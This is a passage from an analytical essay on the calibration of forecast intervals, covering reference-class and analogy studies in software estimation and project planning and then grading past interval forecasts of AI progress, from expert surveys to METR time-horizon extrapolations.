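Calculating intervals from the professionals' past errors raised coverage by 14 percentage points but more than doubled the width. Jørgensen and Sjøberg also lowered the stated confidence level until the calculated intervals had the same 68% coverage as the professionals' own. The calculated intervals were still wider, at 1.7 times the estimate compared with 1.3 times for the professionals' intervals. The professionals were therefore better at judging which tasks were uncertain, but they set nearly all their intervals too narrow. The regression results are much less reliable because they come from a single set of five intervals.

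A short record of past errors widens an interval enough only if it happens to include a bad surprise. Each person had only five to nine past errors to draw on, and one of them came from task 10, which took 56 hours when 11 of the 13 professionals had expected 16 or fewer. The paper prints every estimate, so the effect of this task can be checked. If each interval runs from the person's lowest past error to the highest, 52 of the 65 intervals (80%) contain the actual effort. Without task 10 in the record, only 39 (60%) do, which is worse than the professionals' unaided judgment.

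In an earlier study that Jørgensen and Moløkken summarize, 12 professionals gave 90% intervals for 30 maintenance tasks, again with a database and with feedback after every task. Coverage was 64% on the first ten tasks, 70% on the next ten and 81% on the last ten. By the last ten tasks they had seen many more cases, but they had also had 20 chances to notice that their intervals were missing the actual values. The study can't separate the effect of the cases from that of the feedback.

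### Recalling past errors without using them

Asking people to review their past errors and then set the bounds themselves can have the opposite effect. Jørgensen and Moløkken asked 19 teams at a Norwegian software company to estimate the effort for a web-based system, with a minimum and maximum that they were "almost sure" would contain the actual effort. Nine teams, chosen at random, first had to recall how far off the estimates for similar projects had been.

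On average, these nine teams recalled that 14% of similar projects had overrun by more than 100%, and another 20% by between 50% and 100%. Hardly any had taken much less effort than expected. A team that took this record seriously would have raised both bounds, especially the maximum.

Teams that had reviewed past errors gave a higher minimum than teams that hadn't, averaging 88% of the estimate compared with 71%. Their average maximum was practically the same, at 146% compared with 150%, so reviewing past errors made the average interval about a quarter narrower. One team gave a maximum of 120% even though it recalled that 45% of similar projects had taken more than twice the estimated effort.

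Nobody in the experiment built the system, so the intervals can't be checked against actual effort. But if the teams' memories of their own projects were roughly right, most of their maximums were far too low. Jørgensen and Moløkken suggest that the teams thought they would do better than others had, or wanted to look competent. In related work, a developer said that very wide intervals would suggest a "total lack of competence". Managers rated developers who gave narrow intervals as more skilled, even after learning that those developers were strongly overconfident.

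This supports Yaniv and Foster's view that people narrow their intervals for the recipient's benefit. A pure sampling account does not easily explain it, since the teams had the unfavourable cases in mind and disregarded them. A record can reliably widen an interval only if a rule converts it into bounds, and anyone who departs from those bounds should have to give a reason. Jørgensen and Moløkken recommend something similar, with a statistically trained facilitator to challenge unjustified departures.

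### Whether more analogies improve the central estimate

Most other studies of reference cases measure whether the forecast itself improves, and don't collect intervals. The best-known test of the number of cases is Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). In this procedure, experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each one is to the target, and say which outcome each one points to. An administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule.

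They suspect that without such a structure, people find one case that supports their forecast and stop looking. When American regulators approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied on a single comparable port, Milford Haven in Wales. Critics said at the time that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

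Green and Armstrong gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a hostile takeover and a nurses' pay dispute, with three to six possible outcomes for each. Unaided experts chose the right outcome 32% of the time, compared with 28% expected from guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. The working-paper version, Green and Armstrong (2004), reports the results by the number of analogies each expert supplied.

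| Analogies supplied | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 34% |
| One | 53 | 38% |
| Two or more | 44 | 56% |

The forecasts didn't combine the analogies, so this result isn't clear evidence for using more cases. Each forecast used the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar, and used the others only to break ties. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies, accuracy was 39% or 40%, compared with 46% for the closest analogy alone. A second analogy may have helped by giving the expert a choice, which made the closest one more similar to the conflict. Or experts who could think of two may have known more about that kind of conflict. Green and Armstrong didn't assign the number of analogies at random, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

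In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted his or her own analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, whereas applying the fixed rule to the same analogies would have been right 45% of the time. Like the Norwegian software teams, these experts had relevant cases but didn't follow them.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, reached a different conclusion about pooling. They found that private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies, forecast better from a reference class of deals than from a few familiar ones. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar experiment. Investors first forecast the return on a current deal from its own plan, with a median forecast of about 50%. They then filled in a table of similar deals and saw that their figure was more than double the average return on the closest ones.

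The comparison showed that the forecast was probably too high. It doesn't show how uncertain the investors were or should have been, because the account gives only a median forecast, with no range. A group that lowered its estimate from 50% to 25% could still be far too sure of the new figure.

Lovallo and colleagues also forecast film revenue by combining a reference class with judgments of similarity. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo explains that people rated how similar each film was to 40 others. The method predicted revenue better than regression models did. Film executives seem to use far fewer cases. When McKinsey Quarterly's contributors asked the head of a major studio how many comparable films he typically used, he said one, and that the most he had ever used was two.

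Giving similar films more weight is a reasonable compromise between relying on the closest analogy and treating all 40 films equally, but it reduces the effective number of cases. A standard approximation for that number is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. If five films each get 10% of the weight and the other 35 share the remaining half equally, the 40 films are equivalent to about 17 or 18 equally weighted ones. An interval built from the weighted list needs the correction for a sample of 17 or 18.

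### Many cases from one class, or a few from several

More cases of the same kind don't help if the target belongs to a different kind. The calculation below uses assumed variances to illustrate how much this can matter. It is not a published finding.

Suppose that outcomes within each class are normally distributed with variance σ², and that the class averages are normally distributed around an overall average with variance τ². The forecaster has no cases from the target's class, as when someone forecasts the cost of a new kind of power station from the records of older kinds.

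Imagine first that she has unlimited cases from a single class. She then knows that class's average and standard deviation exactly, and gives the average plus or minus 1.645σ as her 90% interval. The target can differ from that average because her class is unusual, because the target's class is unusual, and because the target is unusual within its class. These three differences are independent, so their variances add up to τ² + τ² + σ². If τ equals σ, the total is 3σ², and

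$$\text{coverage} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{3}}\right) - 1 = 2\,\Phi(0.950) - 1 \approx 66\%$$

where Φ(*z*) is again the share of a standard normal curve below *z*. Her 90% interval misses a third of the time, and no further case from the same class can improve it. How badly she does depends on how much the classes differ. With τ half as large as σ, coverage is 82%, and with τ twice as large it is 42%.

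Now suppose she pools unlimited cases from *K* classes in equal numbers. The average of the pool is closer to the overall average, because unusual classes partly cancel, and its variance around it is τ²/*K*. The distance from the pool's average to the target therefore has variance σ² + τ²(1 + 1/*K*). The pool is also more spread out than a single class. Its variance is σ² + τ²(1 − 1/*K*) on average, because the differences between the sampled classes now show up in the list. Treating the pool as a normal curve with that average variance gives

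$$\text{coverage} \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(1.645\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2(1-1/K)}{\sigma^2+\tau^2(1+1/K)}}\right) - 1$$

When τ equals σ, the results are as follows.

| Classes pooled | Half-width of the 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65σ | 66% |
| 2 | 2.01σ | 80% |
| 4 | 2.18σ | 85% |
| 10 | 2.27σ | 88% |

The figures for more than one class are slightly too high. Four classes sometimes resemble one another by chance, and the narrow intervals that result lose more coverage than unusually wide ones gain. Allowing for this lowers the figure to about 84% for four classes and to between 77% and 78% for two.

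Most of the improvement comes from the second, third and fourth classes. A forecaster with a thousand cases from one class would gain far more from adding a second class than from adding another thousand cases from the first. Variety matters even with only 20 cases. If they all come from one class and she applies Fisher's correction for sample size, her 90% interval covers about 68% of outcomes. If each comes from a different class, the same correction gives the full 90%, because each case is an independent draw from the whole range of classes.

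If classes differ a lot but cases within each class barely differ, a list of cases from four classes holds about as much information as four cases, however long the list is. A forecaster with hundreds of such cases in her spreadsheet is in the same position as the woman who remembered four Asian countries.

Flyvbjerg's averages for rail, bridges and tunnels, and roads have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, which is a very rough estimate of τ for transport projects. The guidelines applied to Edinburgh's tram put the median overrun for rail at about 40% and the 80th percentile at 57%, which on a normal curve implies a standard deviation within the class (σ) of about 20 points. With these values, 90% intervals built from an unlimited list of rail projects would cover about 79% of outcomes for an unsampled kind of transport project. Three averages are too few to estimate τ well,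 and a few extreme overruns would make σ larger and the loss of coverage smaller.

### When extra classes make the interval useless

Pooling makes the interval unnecessarily wide when the forecaster already has the right class. If the target belongs to one of four pooled classes, and τ equals σ, the pooled interval has 90% coverage on average. An interval built from the right class alone would also have 90% coverage, but the pooled interval is 32% wider and its interval score is worse by the same proportion.

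The interval widens quickly as the added classes become less relevant. If τ is five times σ, pooling four classes makes the interval 4.4 times as wide as one built from the right class alone. A city that estimated the cost overrun of a rail line from railways, software, Olympic Games and kitchen renovations would probably include the final figure in its range, but the range would be too wide to set a budget from.

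The regression intervals in Jørgensen and Sjøberg's experiment came close to this, although for a different reason. Their median width was six times the estimate, so a task estimated at 100 hours would have an interval of about 17 to 600 hours. For one task, the lower bound implied that a programmer could work more than five times as fast as anyone in the earlier records. The formula had few data points and predicted effort poorly, so its intervals were wide enough to include implausible values.

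Such an interval would look successful if judged by coverage alone. Before adding a class, a forecaster therefore needs to ask whether its cases could plausibly have come from the same process as the target. In the two-level calculation, this means asking whether she really doesn't know the target's class. If she does know it and has enough cases from it, adding cases from other classes only makes the interval wider.

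### Choosing the class before seeing the answer

Forecasters rarely know which class is right, and they can often choose one that gives the answer they want. A developer who wants approval for a tram can compare it with recent tram lines that opened on budget, while an opponent can choose lines that went over. Flyvbjerg argues that some planners deliberately understate costs to get their projects funded. He presents reference class forecasting as a way to get around both this misrepresentation and honest optimism, but it offers little protection if the same planners choose the class.

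A safer approach is to write down a rule for including cases, such as "every tram line approved in Europe since 1990", before looking at how they turned out. The rule should also cover projects that never finished. If Kahneman's team had listed only completed curricula, it would have found a range of seven to ten years and missed the 40% of teams that gave up.

Famous cases are a particular problem because they are usually famous for how they turned out. Suppose that only the half of projects with the largest overruns attract enough attention to be recorded. A 90% interval from that record covers 90% of that half, or 45% of all projects, and adding more famous failures doesn't change this. A record of celebrated successes would have the same problem in the other direction, and a record of both would exaggerate the spread by leaving out the ordinary projects in between.

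Forecasters can test whether their classes are similar enough by leaving out one whole class at a time, building an interval from the remaining classes, and counting how many of the omitted cases it contains. Jørgensen and Sjøberg's test on 145 tasks left out one task at a time and kept the rest of its group, so the 85% coverage measures how well the method works for another task of a familiar kind. Coverage could have been only 60% for the tasks in a wholly omitted group, and this test would not have detected it.

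This test needs several classes with known outcomes, which are easier to find for railways than for inventions. Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, but points out that most projects are new only to the people planning them. A city's first tram, for example, is new to that city, but many other cities have built trams. When no class clearly contains the target, the spread between plausible classes is part of the uncertainty, so a forecaster who uses only one class will give too narrow an interval, even if they count its cases carefully.

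## How stated intervals about AI progress have fared

Forecasters have given many intervals for AI progress, but only a few sets can be compared with outcomes. In one set, the intervals overlap so little that many must miss the outcome, whatever it is.

### Intervals that cannot all be right

Carlini reported his readers' forecasts in February 2025. For one question, readers gave a 90% interval for the share of other participants that the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a major programming contest in 2027. No percentage fell inside more than half of the intervals, so at least half of the readers will miss, although any of them could have answered 0% to 100%, which would be sure to contain the result.

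The argument works because everyone was answering the same question, which has one true answer. Imagine ten readers, five of whom say 20% to 50% while the other five say 60% to 90%. An outcome of 40% would fall inside the first five intervals, 80% would fall inside the other five, and 55% would fall inside none. Since no outcome can fall inside more than half of the intervals, we can tell before 2027 that these 90% intervals will have less than 90% coverage.

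A single question can't show whether forecasters are overconfident, because well-calibrated people sometimes miss together. But if their 90% intervals miss one time in ten on average, half or more of them can miss on at most one question in five. Carlini gives the figure of one half only for the programming question, but he found consistent overconfidence across all the questions, which shared bad luck would not explain.

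Overlap sets only an upper limit on coverage. If all ten imaginary readers had said 20% to 50%, their intervals would have overlapped perfectly, but an outcome of 85% would still have fallen outside all of them. Carlini thought OpenAI's o3 model probably scored above 90% already, so actual coverage could be well below half.

The naive sampling model predicts more agreement than this if people recall four cases each. Suppose every reader takes the range of *n* cases drawn independently from the same class. The range misses the class's median only if all *n* cases fall on the same side of the median, so the range contains the median with probability 1 − 2 × (½)ⁿ. That is 50% for two cases, 75% for three and 88% for four. If the model is right, Carlini's readers either used about two cases each or drew their cases from different classes. Different classes seem quite likely for a question about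 AI, because people disagree about what the technology resembles.

Carlini's questions concern 2027 and 2030, so a count of hits has to wait.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

People did much better in a survey about what would happen in 2025, run by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the answers of the 421 participants, who mostly came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

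Participants could add an 80% interval to their forecasts. Five of the questions asked for the best AI score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
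| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

By these percentages, about 702 of 906 intervals, or 77%, contained the truth, close to the stated 80%. In Soll and Klayman's first experiment, by comparison, 80% intervals contained the truth 48% of the time.

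Part of the difference probably comes from who gave intervals. Only 149 of the 380 people who answered the RE-Bench question gave a valid interval, and those who did may be more careful than the rest.

Participants also had more information than people taking a general-knowledge quiz. They saw the current value of each quantity, and the best score on a fixed benchmark can't fall or exceed 100%. After o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, the answer had to lie between 71.7% and 100%, and an interval from 75% to 95% covers most of that range. Revenue had no upper limit, and its intervals had the lowest coverage.

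Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing the review. If the OSWorld coverage figure was calculated before that change, the correct figure is probably lower, because the new outcome is further from the median forecast. Even if OSWorld coverage fell by 20 points, overall coverage would still be about 75%.

The revenue forecasts were wrong mainly because they were centred too low. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year from the $4.7 billion given in the survey. That figure was out of date, and the companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8 times.

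### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

Earlier forecasts of benchmark scores went badly. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's results with the pooled forecasts.

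Two of the four outcomes fell outside the 90% intervals. On MATH, a set of contest problems, the forecasters expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1%, but the result was 67.5%. The other two outcomes, on image and video recognition, fell inside the intervals. If well-calibrated forecasters answered four unrelated questions, two or more of their 90% intervals would miss about 5% of the time.

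Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the date the question named. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high rather than far too low.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have contained the result if the software had allowed a wider range. He was 90% sure that his MATH interval would still have missed. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that worked without this limit, predicted the MATH record for 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

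A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested, in hindsight, a reference case that might have helped. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction, almost the same rise as on MATH. If a forecaster had listed first-year gains on 19 benchmarks and LAMBADA's was the largest, the range formula would have put the top of her 90% interval for MATH at about 49%, just short of the actual result. The LAMBADA case was available in 2021, and including it would have made the interval several times wider.

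The forecasters made new predictions in the summer of 2022, after seeing these results. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that the Hypermind range contained the 2023 result on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. In his own published forecasts, the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile on MATH and the 66th on MMLU, both inside his 50% intervals. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well or slightly better.

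*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated in this experiment, but two outcomes are weak evidence for that. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time, they would still contain both of two unrelated outcomes 36% of the time. Tracking forecasters on many milestones six to 24 months away, as the review proposes, would be a much better test.

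### Forecasts without individual intervals

Much of the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress is about their median forecasts. A median should be too low half the time, so a single miss doesn't show that the forecaster's interval was too narrow. Many misses in the same direction show that the medians were biased, but not whether the intervals were too narrow.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060, provides something between a median and an interval. In total, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. The publication reports how much probability each group gave to what happened on four AI questions, including one on when AI would win gold at the International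 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are the chances of a result at least that good or that early, the experts' central 90% interval contained all four outcomes and the superforecasters' contained three. An 80% interval, which leaves 10% in each tail, would have missed one outcome for the experts and three for the superforecasters. These probabilities are for whole groups, so they can't be used to count how many individuals' intervals missed.

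The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so their low forecasts for AI didn't come from a general doubt about new technology. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats this as evidence that the median expert is substantially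 underestimating progress.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the test had only 15 problems. According to a note on the institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each. A system that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 right about 5% of the time. Such a lucky result is more likely when many models are tested and only the best score counts.

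The panel's forecasts of time horizons are also medians. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR, the organization that measures time horizons, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The year-end record can't be lower than that, so the public's median was already too low. The other two medians could still be exceeded in the more than seven months left in the year.

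Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, the best-known fast scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. A scenario follows a single path, so its pace can be compared with events, but it has no interval width to evaluate.

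### The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022

The best result for AI intervals comes from a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace asked leading AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. The 352 who replied gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of success. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in *Asterisk*, Alexander graded the pooled answers and found that only one range had missed, because AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by the range's last date.

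Alexander calls these ranges 90% intervals, but they run from the 10% date to the 90% date, which makes them 80% intervals. By his grading, 11 milestones had arrived, all inside their ranges. Angry Birds was the one miss, so the ranges were right for 11 of 12 milestones, or 92%.

Pooling may explain much of this success, because disagreement between people widens the pooled range. Pooling the forecasts of the ten imaginary readers would give a range that includes an outcome of 80%, even though half the readers' own ranges exclude it. The 2016 count therefore can't show that individual experts gave wide enough ranges.

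Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same questions, and the pooled ranges did far worse. Nine of the milestones had happened by the time Alexander wrote. All nine had counted as hits for the 2016 experts, but eight came before the 2022 survey's 10% date. The 2016 median for winning the World Series of Poker was 2019, the year the program Pluribus beat a former champion, while the 2022 median was 2027.

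Alexander suggests that experts tend to predict the same number of years for a milestone of a given apparent difficulty, no matter when someone asks. In the six years between the two surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later. Such a habit puts the centre of their intervals too late when progress speeds up.

More milestones will probably arrive early. Experts surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2051 for AI to match top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2025. No one seems to have graded the full list again.

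### What the counts can support

The sets with scores so far are small and very different from one another.

| Forecasts | Stated level | Outcomes decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, individuals | 80% | 7 | 77% of 906 intervals hit |
| Hypermind pool for 2022 | 90% | 4 | 2 hit |
| Hypermind pool for 2023 | 90% | 2 | 1 hit |
| Steinhardt's own for 2023 | 90% | 2 | 2 hit |
| Grace's experts, 2016 pool | 80% | 12 | 11 hit |
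| Grace's experts, 2022 pool | 80% | 9 | 1 hit |
| 2022 tournament, AI questions | Group probabilities only | 4 | No individual coverage |
| Longitudinal panel, time horizon and LiveCodeBench Pro | Medians only | None final | No coverage |

The results for Grace's experts depend heavily on when someone counts. Suppose 100 milestones share the same well-calibrated 80% interval, from 2030 to 2060, with a median of 2040. By 2030 about ten have arrived, all before the interval starts, so coverage among the milestones decided so far is 0%. By 2040 another 40 have arrived inside the interval, and coverage is 80%. Just before 2060 it reaches 89%, because 80 of the 90 arrivals fell inside the interval and the late ones are still pending. It settles at 80% only after 2060, when the late ones count as misses.

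Alexander counted the 2022 survey when only early arrivals could have happened, so the single hit in nine makes the experts look worse than they were. A fairer count includes the milestones still pending. If the 10% dates were right, about three of the 32 milestones should arrive before them, but eight already had. Three of the nine had happened before the survey began, so they tested whether the experts were following the news. Without those three, at least five of the remaining 29 (17%) came before their 10% dates, compared with the expected 10%.

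Grading forecasts too early can also make them look more accurate than they are. The 2016 survey still had 20 undecided milestones when Alexander graded it, and any that arrive after their 90% dates will lower the 92% figure. Questions about a level on a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2025, avoid this problem because they all resolve at the same time.

Another difficulty is that many AI questions depend on the same trend. The judges whom Alexander consulted ruled that ChatGPT alone had met five of the 2022 milestones. If the misses on any two of *n* questions have correlation ρ, the questions are worth

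$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating coverage. With a correlation of 0.3, seven questions are worth 2.5 and a hundred are worth only 3.3. Adding more benchmarks does little once the first few have captured the common trend, just as more cases from one reference class do little for an interval.

The 906 intervals in the AI Digest survey were all judged against the same seven outcomes. Average coverage was 77%, but it varied so much between questions that the standard error is about four percentage points, even if the seven outcomes are independent. True coverage on questions of this kind could easily be 70% or 85%. Five of the seven questions were about benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together, so the real uncertainty is larger.

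People also disagree about what AI has achieved. In one of Alexander's tables, AI could already transcribe accented speech as well as a human and build a 3D model from a video, but in another it could do neither. On MATH, Steinhardt excluded a method that would have added about ten points to the 2023 record, because it used training data that the rules didn't allow. A few weeks later, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%, and his readers argued over whether that counted when the human contestants had no calculators.

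Whether a date forecast was a hit can depend on a dispute over whether the milestone was reached. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed likely parity on the institute's own running comparison of human and AI forecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, replied that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market prices they were given to start from. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had already dismissed earlier claims of parity as noise in a small sample, though the company has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. An interval that ended in mid-2026 would be a hit by the institute's account and undecided by the critics'.

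More results are due soon. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to take a new round of the AI Digest survey. The longitudinal panel's 50% interval for the value of leading AI companies in 2026 can also be scored. The median expert expected between $13 million and $21 million per employee. Other forecasts may never get a clear score. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a median of 24 hours, and a 20th percentile of about 15 hours, for the longest task that AI would complete half the time by the end of 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

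### Wrong centre or too little width

An interval that is too low can miss as often as one that is too narrow, but it needs a different fix. The next table shows coverage for 90% intervals when errors follow a normal curve. "Too low" means the centre is one standard deviation below where it should be.

| | Right width | Half the right width |
|---|---|---|
| Right centre | 90% | 59% |
| Centre too low | 74% | 40% |

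A forecaster whose intervals are centred too low but have no other fault could restore 90% coverage by making them 39% wider, or by moving them up without widening them. The direction of the misses helps show which change she needs, because intervals that are only too narrow miss on both sides, while badly centred ones miss mostly on one.

Most of the forecasts that missed on AI underestimated progress. Hypermind's two misses in 2022 and its one miss in 2023 were all too low, and eight milestones in Grace's second survey arrived sooner than the experts expected. The pattern is less clear in the AI Digest survey, where the median was too low on five of the seven questions, but only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the final result, and afterwards it was about 10% above it.

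However, forecasters learn the direction of their error only once the outcomes are known. In 2021 nobody could be sure whether MATH scores would rise slowly or quickly, and an interval that reflected this uncertainty would have included both possibilities. The forecast intervals were therefore too narrow as well as centred in the wrong place. Once several rounds of forecasts have missed on the same side, it makes more sense to move the centre than to keep widening the interval.

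Steinhardt's comparison of forecasts for 2024 separates the two faults, a centre that is too low and an interval that is too narrow, more clearly. In August 2023 he used the Metaculus forecast, which drew on an extra year of news, to estimate how likely scores were to exceed the tournament's upper bounds. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. On MMLU the chances were 50% and 30%. The experts' bounds were less likely to be exceeded because their medians were higher, even though the gap between their median and 95th percentile was smaller. Steinhardt's own median for MATH was almost the same as the experts', 80.7% against 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% against their 95%. Those 2.5 points cut the estimated chance that the score would exceed the bound from 15% to 7%.

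## What AI date forecasts rest on, and whether more reference classes widen them

Most AI forecasts with known outcomes covered only a year or two. Forecasts of when AI will do a month's work unaided, or match human experts at everything, may take decades to resolve. Until then, the best way to judge whether their intervals are wide enough is to check which cases the forecaster used and how many are independent of each other.

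### Extending one trend

METR (2026) published revised time horizons for 14 AI systems in January. The highest belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its horizon at a 50% success rate was 320 minutes. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The number of doublings still needed is

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{167 \times 60}{320}\right) \approx 4.97$$

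The date then depends on how long a doubling takes, and METR's data give three answers, depending on how far back the trend starts.

| Systems released since | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

For the middle fit, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the date between May 2027 and February 2028. That range excludes the dates from the other two fits. It allows for error in the slope of a fit that starts in 2023, but not for the possibility that 2023 was the wrong starting year.

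The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which by itself would put the date anywhere from April 2027 to January 2028. If both errors were at their limits and in the same direction, the date could fall anywhere from January 2027 to June 2028. The slowest fit's date is a month after that range ends.

The three fits share most of their data, so they are not three independent reference classes. Every system in the fit since 2024 is also in the other two, and nearly all the scores come from the same suite of 228 tasks. The exceptions are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose horizons come from an older suite. More importantly, all the systems belong to one technology, and 14 points along one trend amount to little more than one case for judging whether a trend will continue. To get more cases, a forecaster would have to look at exponential trends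 in other technologies and record how long each one lasted.

### How far new data move the dates

In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent systems' horizons, and the correction lowered them by up to 20%. A 20% cut would delay the middle date by about six weeks.

New systems moved the forecast further. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. From there, the three doubling times give dates of January 2027, June 2027 and February 2028. But when METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, and the middle date moved to September 2027. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well.

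METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, and says it often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. At the middle rate, a doubling takes more than four months. None of the tasks takes a human longer than 30 hours, so a forecast for a 167-hour task extrapolates to more than five times the length of any task in the suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of results, has since added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and the warning about measurements above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

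Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes, so the trend since 2023 includes this easier range and may slow on longer tasks.

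The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, which METR treats as known. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, or about two months over the five doublings. The horizons were less stable, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people timed on the tasks were all unusually fast or slow, which would shift the forecast date by another five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

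One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors made a similar point in January, when METR (2026) published his list of the paper's limitations. He still believed the core results but thought many people overstated how precise the measurements were.

### Reasons to expect a different trend

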